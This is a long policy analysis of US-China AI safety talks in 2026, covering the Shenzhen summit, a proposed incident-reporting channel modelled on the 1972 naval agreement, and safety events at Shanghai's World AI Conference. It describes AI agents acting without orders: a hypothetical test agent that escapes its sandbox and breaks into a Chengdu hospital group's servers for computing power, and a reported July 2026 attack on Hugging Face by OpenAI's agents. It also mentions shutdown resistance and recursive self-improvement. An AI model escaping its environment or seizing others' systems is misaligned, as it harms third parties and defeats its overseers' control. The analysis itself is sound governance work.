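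Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese announcement, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), lists the same two results but uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. China's foreign ministry has said only that it respects the American term.

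According to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry said on 28 September that the AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations led by He and Bessent, and that the two teams had already held its first session. The ministry's count of sessions excludes the Geneva talks.

At the foreign ministry the same day, a foreign journalist asked whether this narrow format was closer to the American approach than to China's. China had long wanted a multilateral system that also dealt with ethics. According to Lianhe Zaobao, Guo repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel and said China was also willing to keep talking to the United States. He did not dispute the comparison, which seems fair. Beijing accepted a limited bilateral arrangement but kept its multilateral plans, including WAICO.

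### What the Shenzhen summit produced

Bessent said in September that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and how to communicate in an emergency. In a speech on 10 November, he described plans to share testing methods and create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That month he also said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The results announced in September had not included testing, so such an exchange would have added to them.

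Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reported that Xi called for more coordination against the safety risks of AI and repeated that it must stay under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relations. The account does not mention the incident channel, the sharing of tests or any date for further AI talks. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

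The most specific claim about AI came from Bessent a day later. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that AI should not take "major military actions" on its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries his remarks in full. If Beijing confirmed this agreement, it would go well beyond the 2024 nuclear statement. However, neither side included it in a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

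Bessent's wording also leaves the scope open, and without a written text each government can choose the reading it prefers. A drone that selects which truck to hit makes a military decision, but few officers would call hitting one truck a major military action. An agreement covering "any" decision would restrict weapons that both armed forces are developing, while one covering only "major" decisions might restrict very little.

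Trump's remarks that week are hard to combine into one policy. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that he said both he and Xi wanted regulations. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails 'super intelligence' while calls for caution at APEC summit* reports that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI in his speech to the APEC leaders. He may accept national rules and bilateral warnings but reject international rules. In that case, the incident channel can survive, but an international inspectorate for AI has no chance while he is president.

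The officials had not yet held their own session, but the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November and were preparing the agenda and participant list through the trade mechanism. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How an incident channel would work

Bessent's notification mechanism would be closer to a system for reporting accidents. Journalists often compare the planned channel to the Cold War "red telephone", a direct line between leaders for a crisis, but officials would use the mechanism fairly often, for events that might never reach a president. They would therefore find out whether it worked before a real emergency. To use it this way, the two governments would have to settle five things.

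1. **What counts as an incident.** Stephen Wu, an investor whom AFP interviewed for The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether a stolen model, an intrusion with the help of AI or a market crash would count. Bessent has mentioned runaway agents and non-state actors. A workable definition might cover any AI system that enters computers in the other country without its operator's permission, even if it does no damage, and any theft of a model that could help build weapons.
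2. **Who reports.** The developer or the victim usually notices first, so companies have to tell their own government before it can tell the other. Chinese rules give ordinary network operators at most four hours to report a serious cybersecurity incident. California gives developers of frontier models 15 days for a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. There is no general federal deadline in the United States, so Washington could promise Beijing a quick warning and then learn of the event too late to give one.
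3. **Who receives the report.** The channel needs a named office in each capital with staff on duty day and night, interpreters, and engineers within reach. Bessent and He can negotiate the channel, but neither can answer it at three in the morning.
4. **How fast the warning must come.** A first notice within hours could give only the time, the affected systems and whether the attack is still going on. An explanation of the cause could follow days later. If the governments demanded both at once, officials would either delay the warning or guess at the cause.
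5. **What the receiver may do.** It could block addresses, warn hospitals and power companies, ask questions and request that the other side keep its records. The harder matter is whether it may publish the notice or use it to justify sanctions. If it may, officials will hesitate before they report anything embarrassing.

Companies have a similar reason to hesitate before reporting an incident. Now Finance, a Hong Kong news site, reports that Bessent blamed OpenAI's management for its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Holding developers responsible gives them more reason to be careful. But a company that expects its report to be used as evidence against it will consult its lawyers before calling the government, which could easily take up the first day.

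### The agreement between the navies

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, Graylin's example of a deal between adversaries, in May 1972. During the 1960s their warships had followed each other closely, pointed guns at each other and sometimes collided. The agreement required captains to keep clear of the other side's formations and to announce manoeuvres with agreed signals, and it banned them from simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships. Each side generally gave three to five days' notice of exercises that would endanger ships or aircraft.

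After a collision, the navies exchanged information through their attachés in Washington and Moscow, and delegations met every year to review complaints. The agreement set no limit on either fleet, and no court assigned blame. Naval officers ran the meetings, so the participants could recognize reckless seamanship and correct it in their own fleets.

Much of this would suit AI. The two governments could agree on a list of incident types, fixed contacts and a yearly review by engineers, while remaining rivals in everything else. The full title of Kelly and colleagues' paper calls for "a habit of talking" before the first crisis. The yearly naval meetings created such a habit, which is probably the most valuable part to copy.

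The comparison fails, first, because an AI agent is harder to identify than a warship. A destroyer flies a flag, and the other ship's crew can photograph it. An AI agent may attack through rented computers in a third country, and the victim may not know that an AI system is behind the attack.

The navies also commanded every ship the agreement covered, so an admiral could order captains to keep their distance. Governments do not command the companies that build frontier models, and they have even less control over the people who download and run open-weight models such as Kimi K3.

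The most important difference is that the 1972 agreement set rules for how captains should behave, while the AI channel would only establish when officials should call each other. The navies could build on international rules for avoiding collisions that sailors already followed. AI agents have no equivalent rules, and neither government is likely to stop hacking the other. The channel therefore has to help officials distinguish accidents from deliberate intrusions, which is much harder than stopping captains from aiming their guns.

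### An agent attacks without orders

Suppose an American company is testing an agent that looks for software flaws. On a Friday night, without orders from anyone, the agent gets out of its test environment and breaks into the servers of a hospital group in Chengdu to use their computing power.

On Saturday morning the hospital's engineers notice the intrusion, trace it to an American cloud provider and report it to the Chinese authorities, who must decide whether the United States is attacking Chinese hospitals. The state security minister has already named American models as a threat to critical infrastructure, so some of his colleagues will assume that it is. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whom The Straits Times quotes from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warns that in such a case it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under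 way.

If the two governments had a channel, the Chinese office could send its American counterpart the times and addresses and ask for any related information. The American office would contact the cloud provider, which would identify the customer. The developer would stop the agent, search its records and tell the American office which other systems the agent had entered. The American office would pass this on, along with a description of the traces Chinese engineers should look for, without needing to share the model's weights or the company's test questions.

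Chinese officials could check part of this story. If the Americans said that the developer had stopped the agent at noon, the intrusions should have ended then, and the records on the hospital's servers should match the developer's. But they could not verify that nobody had ordered the intrusions, and an intelligence agency might blame a deliberate operation on a runaway agent. The excuse would become less credible each time a government used it, so both sides have some reason to use it only for real accidents.

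The developer may take days to realise what has happened. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, the attack took place on 11–13 July 2026, and the company discovered on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. In the Chengdu case, the American office might honestly reply on Saturday that it knew of no such test, then have to correct itself a week later. Beijing could easily take the correction as proof that the first answer was a lie. The governments should therefore agree in advance to treat first answers as provisional.

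Chinese secrecy could also slow the exchange. If the agent had used a previously unknown flaw, the Chinese government would need to exempt the channel from its rules on undisclosed vulnerabilities. Without an exemption, the Americans would learn that the agent had broken in but not how.

The channel would help least if the roles were reversed and the agent ran on an open-weight Chinese model. A user in Brazil could direct it to attack a hospital in Ohio without the Chinese developer or the Chinese government knowing. Beijing could advise on how the model usually behaves but could not stop the agent, so Washington would have to ask Brazil for help.

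### Why talks stall

The two governments sent different kinds of officials to Geneva. According to Geopolitechs, the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, supported by the CAC and the science, industry and planning authorities. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and brought specialists in AI safety and critical technologies. Beijing treated the dialogue largely as a way to stabilise relations, somewhat like earlier talks on climate, whereas Washington wanted to manage specific risks. An American official could therefore consider a meeting a failure because it settled nothing technical, while a Chinese official could be satisfied that the same meeting had taken place.

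The officials leading the talks are now better matched, since Bessent and He both run their countries' trade talks. They also have direct access to their presidents, which a technical agency lacks. But neither man's office tests AI models. CAISI, the American institute that does, is part of the Commerce Department, which Bessent has publicly criticised for failing to blacklist a company in a chip-smuggling affair. In China, too, most of the expertise is outside the regulator. The governments have not said whether CAISI or any Chinese laboratory will take part.

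This shortage of technical judgement matters more as the agenda becomes more practical. Diplomats can negotiate a sentence about human control without knowing how a model works, but they need engineers to judge whether a company's records show that an agent acted on its own, or whether a test result is reliable enough to use. Unless engineers attend, each delegation will have to take such questions home, and the answers may come too late to be useful.

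Officials also leave their posts. Tarun Chhabra, who helped lead the American delegation in Geneva, later went to work for Anthropic, and Trump replaced the rest of the White House team when he returned. Trump has about two years left in office, and the Communist Party will choose a new leadership in 2027, when He Lifeng will be 72. A channel that depends on two men who know each other could disappear when they leave, so written procedures matter more than their good relationship.

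Chips are the most frequent source of friction between the two governments. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips abroad. According to Mint, the rule was written by the National Security Council and the Treasury, which leads the AI talks. Beijing objected to it more than to any other measure that week, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. He Weiwen, a researcher at a Beijing think tank, told Global Times in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that the United States needed to deal with the problems it had created.

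Chinese companies and laboratories also want Washington to take them off its lists. A delisting request can be reasonable if it concerns an institution that does safety research, such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. But if Washington delisted a company merely because Beijing had agreed to attend a meeting, it could expect Beijing to ask for more the next time. Washington would do better to ask for something it could check, such as evidence that the institution does no military work. American officials could then defend the decision as consistent with the list's purpose.

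Placing AI in the trade talks makes such bargains easier to propose. It also exposes the AI dialogue to disputes over soybeans and rare earths, and the trade truce has a January deadline. But both governments badly want the trade talks to continue, so the AI dialogue may be safer there than in a separate committee, which few people would miss if it ended.

A channel for AI talks could be suspended during a political dispute, as a military hotline was. Beijing suspended the hotline, which was meant for crises, in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Defence officials met in Washington on 2–3 November 2026 to work on crisis communication, a separate task that the presidents had agreed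 in September to speed up, as ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) notes. An AI channel would be safer if both sides promised in writing to keep it open during other disputes, though neither could force the other to answer.

### Positions on how to negotiate

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, favours narrow talks combined with maximum pressure on China. His position assumes that the American lead protects the United States better than a Chinese promise could, and that Beijing will discuss shared dangers even while Washington restricts its access to chips. The Shenzhen summit somewhat supports the second assumption, since Xi welcomed Trump warmly and spoke of cooperation on AI three days after the new restrictions. Bessent holds a similar view and calls the technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese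 models.

The best reply to McGuire is that it is easier to talk under pressure than to act. Xi made no concessions in Shenzhen. An incident channel requires Chinese officials to disclose accidents to a government that is trying to hold back their industry, and they could report less without closing the channel. McGuire's approach may therefore lead to meetings but reduce the information shared in them.

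Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, also wants narrow talks, but she rejects the idea of an AI race because it increases mistrust and weakens incentives for safety. In views that Concordia AI collected around the May summit, she calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommends starting where both sides clearly share a risk. Her examples include technical exchanges on evaluation, common terminology, exercises in which officials rehearse an AI emergency, and a way to communicate about incidents. The strongest argument for the incident channel is her fear that one side could mistake a malfunctioning system for a deliberate attack.

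She assumes that officials can keep these subjects apart from the rest of the rivalry. A critic could answer that chips have come up in every round of talks since Geneva, and that almost any evaluation reveals something about a model's capabilities. This is a serious objection to joint tests of dangerous skills, but a much weaker one to an emergency exercise, in which officials on both sides work through an invented accident and disclose nothing about their models. The two governments could hold such an exercise before agreeing on anything else.

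Cai Cuihong of Fudan University puts more weight on how the talks are set up, and wants them to be reciprocal, limited in scope and open to other countries. She writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk assessments or compliance rules that the United States had defined alone. She also warns against using AI security as an excuse to restrict civilian models, open-source software or scientific exchange. Poorer countries should have a say, she argues, because rules made by a few technological powers would also affect them.

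She assumes that rules last only if those who must follow them helped to write them. This is probably true of definitions and thresholds. On reciprocity, Americans can answer that their leading companies publish safety reports while most Chinese releases come without any test results, so equal exchange would require more new disclosure from China than from the United States. Openness also has a practical drawback, because an emergency line with 50 members would be slow and would leak information. The naval agreement suggests a way to avoid this. It was only between Washington and Moscow, and Britain and several other NATO countries later signed similar agreements with the Soviet Union.

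Graylin and colleagues, writing for the Asia Society, prefer a practical agenda in which officials begin with modest tasks, such as agreeing on a shared vocabulary for incidents, and take up harder ones once those have worked. They assume that small successes build the trust and experienced staff that later negotiations need. This approach fits what the two governments have done since September better than any plan for a comprehensive treaty. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers a "grand bargain" on AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

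The danger is that the two governments stop after the easy stage. They followed the nuclear statement of 2024 with 18 months of silence, and an unused incident channel could likewise serve as an excuse. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published by the Chinese magazine Caixin five days after the Shenzhen summit, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such duties might keep an agent from escaping, whereas an incident channel can only limit the damage afterwards. Companies would have to spend money and time on these duties, so agreeing to them would test the two governments' commitment far more than a telephone line does.

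## How the World AI Conference works, and what safety exchange it has hosted

The World AI Conference (WAIC), held in Shanghai each July, is mainly a trade fair and a diplomatic event, but many of the people who work on AI safety in China also attend. In 2026 a foreign researcher could hear Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen speak there within four days, and talk to company engineers, visiting scientists and diplomats between sessions.

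### The organisers and what they put on

Six central government ministries and commissions host the conference with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the China Association for Science and Technology and the Shanghai city government, according to Xinhua's *The 2026 World AI Conference opens in Shanghai* (2026). The six include the foreign ministry and the state economic planning agency. The CAC, which decides which chatbots may launch, helps host the event where companies exhibit them.

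Most visitors come for the exhibition. In 2026 the organisers expected it to exceed 100,000 square metres for the first time, with more than 1,100 companies and 3,000 products. Robots filled a floor, and some took six minutes to make a cup of tea, according to Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China’s AI Industry Is Growing Up*. At the close, officials announced 32 AI projects in Shanghai worth more than 40.9 billion yuan ($6.05 billion) and estimated intended purchases at 20.36 billion yuan, 25% more than the year before. These figures come from Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), which also covers diplomacy but mentions no safety results.

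National leaders speak in a separate building across the street from the exhibition hall. Since 2024 the conference has also included a High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. Representatives of about 80 countries and international organisations attended the meeting in 2026.

The rest of the programme consists of forums, 158 of them in 2026 according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). They vary widely in standing. Concordia AI explains that the main forum is in effect an extension of the opening ceremony and has the backing of several ministries. In 2025 two plenary sessions ranked just below it, followed by more than 100 smaller forums. The most common forum subject in 2026 was applications, followed by computing power.

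WAIC Academic, a research conference chaired by Yao, took place on 18 July 2026. It accepted 57 of 282 submissions, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC Academic to give China a bigger role* (2026). NeurIPS, the conference that Chinese institutions boycotted that spring, receives more than 20,000 submissions a year, so the Shanghai event is not yet a substitute.

### Who can hold a safety forum

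Outsiders can only infer the rules for holding a forum from who has held one. In 2025 CnAISDA organised a plenary session on development and safety, and Shanghai AI Lab and a district government organised another on science. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG) has held a forum four years running, according to its *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026). A small organisation outside the state can also get a place on the programme, as Concordia AI has.

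Foreign organisations take part as partners of a Chinese host. UN agencies supported Tsinghua's forum in 2026. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, and two Oxford groups co-hosted the workshop on early warning with Concordia and two Tsinghua centres. Since 2017, Chinese law has generally required a foreign non-profit without an office in China to hold temporary events, such as a safety forum, through a Chinese partner, which has to file them with the authorities.

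It is less clear who approves speakers and topics. Officials often open the safety events, as a deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government did at Concordia's forum in 2024 and an executive vice-mayor did at CnAISDA's plenary in 2025. They would be unlikely to appear without knowing the programme, so the city presumably sees it beforehand, but how much the city changes it is unknown.

### What people say in public and in private

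Speakers can discuss extreme risks openly. At the main forum in 2025, Zheng Nanning, a former university president who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that AI systems in charge of their own training could exceed human forecasts and control. The head of CAICT, Yu Xiaohui, told the safety plenary that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Neither man was known for discussing such dangers in public.

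The language at the conference becomes more specific away from the leaders' stage. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America writes in DigiChina that officials and academics at the 2026 conference used careful phrases that companies would later interpret as guidance. In the smaller forums, she heard people ask whether AI agents should have legal liability, whether humanoid robots need identity numbers for safety monitoring, and which technical standards should apply when agents from different countries interact. Foreign safety researchers could contribute to discussion of any of these questions.

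People speak more frankly in private. Those who told Graylin that developers find the existing rules burdensome, and that regulators mostly use "safety" to mean information control, would probably not have said so on a stage that the CAC helps to pay for or approve. But private remarks can also mislead. Laboratory leaders assured him that they felt no government pressure to stop releasing their models' weights, in the same month that newspapers reported plans for export controls on advanced models. Graylin and colleagues offered three explanations: the laboratories had not heard of the plans, officials were still arguing about them, or the controls would be narrower than a general end to open weights. The draft that the ministries published in October, which promises automatic licences for new open models, fits the last explanation best.

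### From Xi's letter to Xi's visit

Shanghai started the conference in 2018, a year after China's first national AI strategy, and for years safety was a small part of it. The city wanted to attract companies and researchers from around the world, according to Thome (2026) in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*. The State Council and the industry ministry were among the bodies that approved and co-hosted the first conference. In a letter to the conference, Xi called AI an opportunity and listed security among the new issues it would raise, along with law, employment, ethics and governance. In 2019 the best-known event was a debate between Elon Musk and Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba.

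The conference's political rank rose in 2024, when Premier Li Qiang became the most senior official to attend so far. Shanghai's Party secretary announced the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, whose five themes include "maintaining AI safety", promoting development and improving people's quality of life.

The following day Concordia AI held a forum on frontier safety that covered the subject in much more depth. Concordia AI (2024) lists sessions on safety research, testing, guidance and international governance, each with Chinese and foreign speakers. The speakers included Gao Wen, the director of Peng Cheng Laboratory, which the US Commerce Department added to its entity list six months later. A panel of one American and three Chinese scientists agreed that existing training methods could not ensure that models were safe. Zhang Ya-Qin wanted 10% of AI research and development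 to go to safety, while the law professor Ji Weidong supported raising that share to a third.

Some of the most useful remarks were about how to cooperate. Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading American AI companies, asked for a shared vocabulary so that terms such as "red-teaming" (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) would mean the same thing in different countries. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recommended "safety in parallel" before "safety by agreement". American and Chinese experts would first compare good practice, which each country could adopt by itself, and their leaders could negotiate later. The idea of a shared vocabulary seems widely liked, but the definitions take longer to write than a forum lasts, and two years later people at the conference were still proposing one, this time for incidents.

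Li returned in 2025 and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. According to Geopolitechs (2025), his speech focused on treating AI as a public good. The conference also released the Global AI Governance Action Plan, whose 13 proposals include several on safety: a worldwide framework for sharing information about threats, ways to trace misuse, more research on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), and technical safety guidelines for open-source communities. But the plan did not name a government body to carry them out. Concordia also points out that it appeared under the conference's name rather than directly under the central government's, which makes it easier to ignore.

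CnAISDA's plenary that year was the conference's first flagship session explicitly about safety, though the number of forums on safety and governance hardly changed, from 15 in 2024 to 16 in 2025. The renewed company pledge was released at the plenary, along with a website describing 43 common practices for carrying it out. The descriptions were too general to show what any one company does.

Geoffrey Hinton, apparently on his first visit to China, spoke to audiences and also met Shanghai's Party secretary and Long Teng, a vice-minister of science and technology. He told Long that AI must remain under human control and was a promising area for cooperation. Long gave the standard reply that China attached great importance to both development and safety. No policy is known to have followed from the meeting, but few foreign scientists get to make this argument to a vice-minister in person.

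Xi attended in person for the first time in July 2026 and called for AI to stay under human control, according to *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (Vaid, 2026). China and 28 other countries had founded WAICO the day before. Three government bodies used the occasion to publish plans for international work on AI. The CAC's plan was a cooperation initiative on trustworthy agents, with a security framework for an agent's whole life cycle. ASPI calls the conference a "shopfront" for Chinese products and ideas about governance, and expects the ministries to use AI to build contacts abroad.

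The 2026 chair's statement, which Jiemian prints in full, has 15 points, four of them mainly about safety. The statement calls on leading AI companies to develop models prudently and fit them with guardrails. It also calls for clear limits on what agents may decide, ways to trace what they did, and crisis management and emergency response "on a global scale" against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI. A chair's statement gives the host's account of a meeting, and the other participants do not have to sign it. Foreign officials can quote it to Beijing when they propose an emergency procedure, but they cannot cite it as an agreement.

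### How many people came, and who came from the West

Attendance is growing, but the published figures measure different things. For 2026, Sixth Tone gives more than 400,000 visits, while Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC* (2026) gives about 200,000 tickets. Both may be right, because one person can visit on several days. For 2025, *Expanding horizons*, by Maincode, an Australian company that took part, gives more than 300,000 visitors. If that figure is also for visits, attendance grew by about a third in a year. Thome cites an online audience of more than two billion in 2024, up from 253 million in 2020, which can only be a count of views.

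The organisers counted 1,568 experts in 2026, including 432 foreign speakers, or slightly more than a quarter. They gave no comparison with 2025, so the number does not show whether the conference has become more international. The 432 also includes speakers on every subject, from quantum computing to heart disease, so it gives little indication of how many came to discuss safety.

Thome sees a decline in American representation as US-China relations worsened. Earlier speakers included Musk, former secretary of state Henry Kissinger and former Google head Eric Schmidt. In 2025 Schmidt and Harry Shum, a former Microsoft executive, discussed on the main stage how the two countries could help keep AI under human control. Schmidt proposed red lines and staff exchanges, and Shum suggested joint basic research and regular talks on specific topics. None of the prominent Western technologists and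 former officials Thome lists from earlier years came in 2026. Frontier AI executives did join the G7 leaders in Évian, France, that summer, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

It is harder to establish whether the laboratories themselves attended. Meserole represented them, at least indirectly, at Concordia's forum in 2024. According to a report from the following year, Musk's company xAI was the only major American laboratory to send staff. Concordia's account of the 2025 conference lists no employees of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which fits the report. The only person it connects to xAI is Dan Hendrycks, an outside adviser who directs his own safety organisation. He signed the scientists' Shanghai statement, but their meeting ended before the conference opened. The report is therefore plausible but unconfirmed, and the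 evidence that the other laboratories sent no one is stronger than the evidence that xAI sent staff.

Western governments have had little visible involvement. At the 2024 forum, a scientist from the French research institute Inria presented the findings of his government's AI commission. China held a ministerial meeting with more than 30 countries and international organisations in 2025, but Concordia thinks it was mostly about cooperation with developing countries, and the published summary gave little weight to safety. The national leaders who came in 2026 were from Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand. Delegates from Britain, the Netherlands and the United States were also in Shanghai, along with science officials from foreign embassies, but the organisers do not say whether the delegates represented their governments.

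### Concordia AI's forum in July 2026

Concordia called its 2026 event the Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum. The speakers included Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, and Xue Lan, a Chinese government adviser, alongside Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report; Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy; and Alondra Nelson, who led the White House science office for part of Biden's presidency. No other public event at the conference is known to have had such a range of senior safety people.

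Concordia AI names open weights, recursive self-improvement and global governance as the main topics. Open weights were an urgent topic that week because Moonshot AI had just announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights later. The release was days or weeks away, so people who argued that developers should test models before releasing their weights had a current example.

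In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same faster. Zheng had raised the subject on the main stage a year earlier. It is difficult for a Chinese laboratory because automating research is also a way to catch up with American companies that have more computing power.

Brian Tse, Concordia's chief executive, told Sixth Tone that many experts at the conference's forums feared that threats were developing faster than society's defences. He said he had noticed more discussion in China of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Sixth Tone also reported that concern was shifting from harmful content that models generate to the risks of agents. Two years earlier, speakers at Concordia's forum had spent much of their time discussing whether safety tests worked at all.

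The forum does not seem to have produced a joint statement. Concordia published a summary of the speakers' main points on 11 August. It also launched the new version of its risk monitoring platform at the conference. The platform is probably more useful than another declaration, because foreign laboratories can use its results to choose which models to examine.

Both technical topics appeared in official texts within three months. TC260's September framework mentions self-improving AI, and the October draft export controls cover frontier model weights. Zhou chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, so he could have brought an argument from the forum to the committee. But the framework's drafters must have done most of their work before July, and Chinese officials were already discussing export controls before the conference. The forum and the officials were more likely responding to the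 same events.

### CnAISDA's closed evening on critical infrastructure

On the evening of 18 July, CnAISDA invited more than 70 people to a closed discussion at the West Bund convention centre. Tsinghua University's I-AIIG (2026) describes it in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”*. Three of the four co-hosts were Tsinghua institutes. The fourth was the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, a think tank within the state's foreign-language publishing group, whose job is to explain China to foreigners. The guests included members of delegations from Britain, the United States, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and India.

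Yao opened the meeting by describing Tsinghua's work on safety benchmarks and automated evaluation of frontier models. He sorted the risks into misuse, loss of control over systems that pursue long tasks, and "cognitive erosion", which presumably means that people who rely on AI lose the habit of thinking for themselves. He said trust would have to come from open methods, shared standards and tests that others could reproduce.

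The three speakers after him presented ways to assess AI capability or safety. Xue Lan spoke about how to assess a country's AI capability. Earlier that day he had presented a draft index covering 92 countries, which showed that in many of them AI was developing faster than the institutions to govern it. Xu Wei of Tsinghua discussed AI safety benchmarks. Xu Jia of Shanghai AI Lab introduced a Safety Capability Maturity Model. Such models grade how well an organisation manages safety, from improvised efforts to routine, documented procedures, so they assess the developer and not only its product.

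The guests then discussed how to evaluate models, whether countries could recognise each other's standards, and what AI safety institutes are for. The last question matters to CnAISDA, which can introduce foreign institutes to Chinese evaluators but in 2025 was not equipped to test models itself.

Tsinghua's account does not attribute any remark to a foreign guest, as one would expect of a closed meeting. More surprisingly, it mentions critical infrastructure only in the title. It does not report whether anyone discussed what a power company should do if an AI agent got into its network, or which government the company's engineers should call. The chair's statement two days later did name finance, electricity, telecommunications and transport as sectors under threat, but governments had already expressed that concern.

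The organisers announced no joint text, test or date for another meeting. CnAISDA promised to continue its research on evaluation and strengthen its exchanges with safety institutes abroad. Mutual recognition came up at TC260's working group in March and again at this meeting in July. The chair's statement also supports it, for standards in general. No Chinese body is publicly known to have agreed since then with a foreign institute to accept a particular test. The published account suggests that foreign delegates heard Chinese evaluators describe their methods that evening, and that both sides came away with contacts.

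### Arguments for going

The best reason to attend is that one trip can replace many separate meetings. A researcher who wanted to meet Yao, Zhou and Xue separately would need three appointments in two cities, and might get none of them. On 18 July 2026, she could have visited WAIC Academic, Tsinghua's public forum and, with an invitation, CnAISDA's evening event. At Tsinghua's forum, she would have seen the launch of a safety framework for agents and heard a Huawei vice-president discuss how China could contribute to global governance. Conference tickets reportedly resold for more than 1,000 yuan (about $150), much less than the price of the flight.

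Shanghai is also convenient for Chinese participants, some of whom cannot easily travel to the United States. Junior engineers are rarely invited to dialogues abroad, but those in Shanghai can take the metro to the conference.

Foreign visitors can learn things at the conference that nobody publishes in English. Triolo could tell that the discussion of safety had developed because he had also attended the year before. Graylin returned with a ranked list of what Chinese companies want from Washington, and learned that Huawei no longer expects to get off the American lists. These are impressions from conversations, but they can help a negotiator tell a serious request from a routine complaint.

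Although the CAC is a host, the published accounts of the safety events in 2024, 2025 and 2026 do not name any of its officials among the speakers. The officials who spoke came from the city, the planning agency and the science ministry. A visitor can meet laboratories, scientists and people who advise the CAC, but may not be able to meet the regulator's own officials.

### Arguments against going

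The host decides what the conference is about, and Beijing mainly wants to promote Chinese industry and win support from developing countries. Most of the chair's 15 points deal with growth, energy, trade, data and culture. A foreign scientist who comes to discuss AI systems escaping human control therefore lends her name to a much wider programme, including positions on trade that she may not share. Britain and France also used their AI summits to attract investment, but they have a free press that could report any objections she raised to the host's position.

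Chinese officials and state media can also use prominent guests' attendance as publicity. Two weeks after the 2025 conference, Xinhua quoted Schmidt praising the "tremendous progress" of Chinese AI models. The city's closing report for 2026 lists 11 winners of the Turing Award, the Nobel Prize or the Fields Medal as a sign of success. A laureate counts toward that total even if he spends his speech warning that AI could escape human control. Readers of the official summaries of Hinton's 2025 meetings likewise learned mostly that a famous scientist had met Chinese leaders.

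This drawback is real but probably small for most safety researchers, who are not famous enough to be worth advertising. It is larger for a minister, a laureate or the head of a laboratory. They can reduce it by publishing their speeches in full, as Concordia did with the recordings of its 2024 forum, and by refusing to let the organisers list them as supporters of a text they haven't seen.

A more serious weakness is that the conference lasts only four days. Speakers at a forum have perhaps 15 minutes each, and nobody has to report the next year on what became of a proposal, such as Meserole's shared vocabulary or the 2025 action plan. The organisers could fix part of this with little effort by requiring the chair of each safety forum to begin by reporting what happened to the previous year's proposals. Participants would then at least know which ones had been dropped.

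Staying away also has drawbacks. Chinese safety researchers use the presence of people like Bengio and Hinton to show their own officials that the subject is respectable. If foreigners came only to sell chips or sign trade deals, the conference would go on, but safety would have a weaker place in it. Graylin makes a similar case for taking part in WAICO. The argument is stronger for the conference, because visitors can attend a forum without joining anything.

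### What to do in Shanghai and what to do elsewhere

A foreign safety researcher should go to Shanghai to find a partner and agree on a small project, such as a joint test of whether AI agents resist shutdown, using published tasks and open-weight models. She could ask evaluators from Shanghai AI Lab which tools they use, how many attempts they give each model, and what they count as resistance. She would settle more in two hours with the engineers who run the tests than directors would in months of emails. She would need to clear the trip with her university first, and choose a subject that doesn't require either side to discuss unpublished vulnerabilities or secret test questions.

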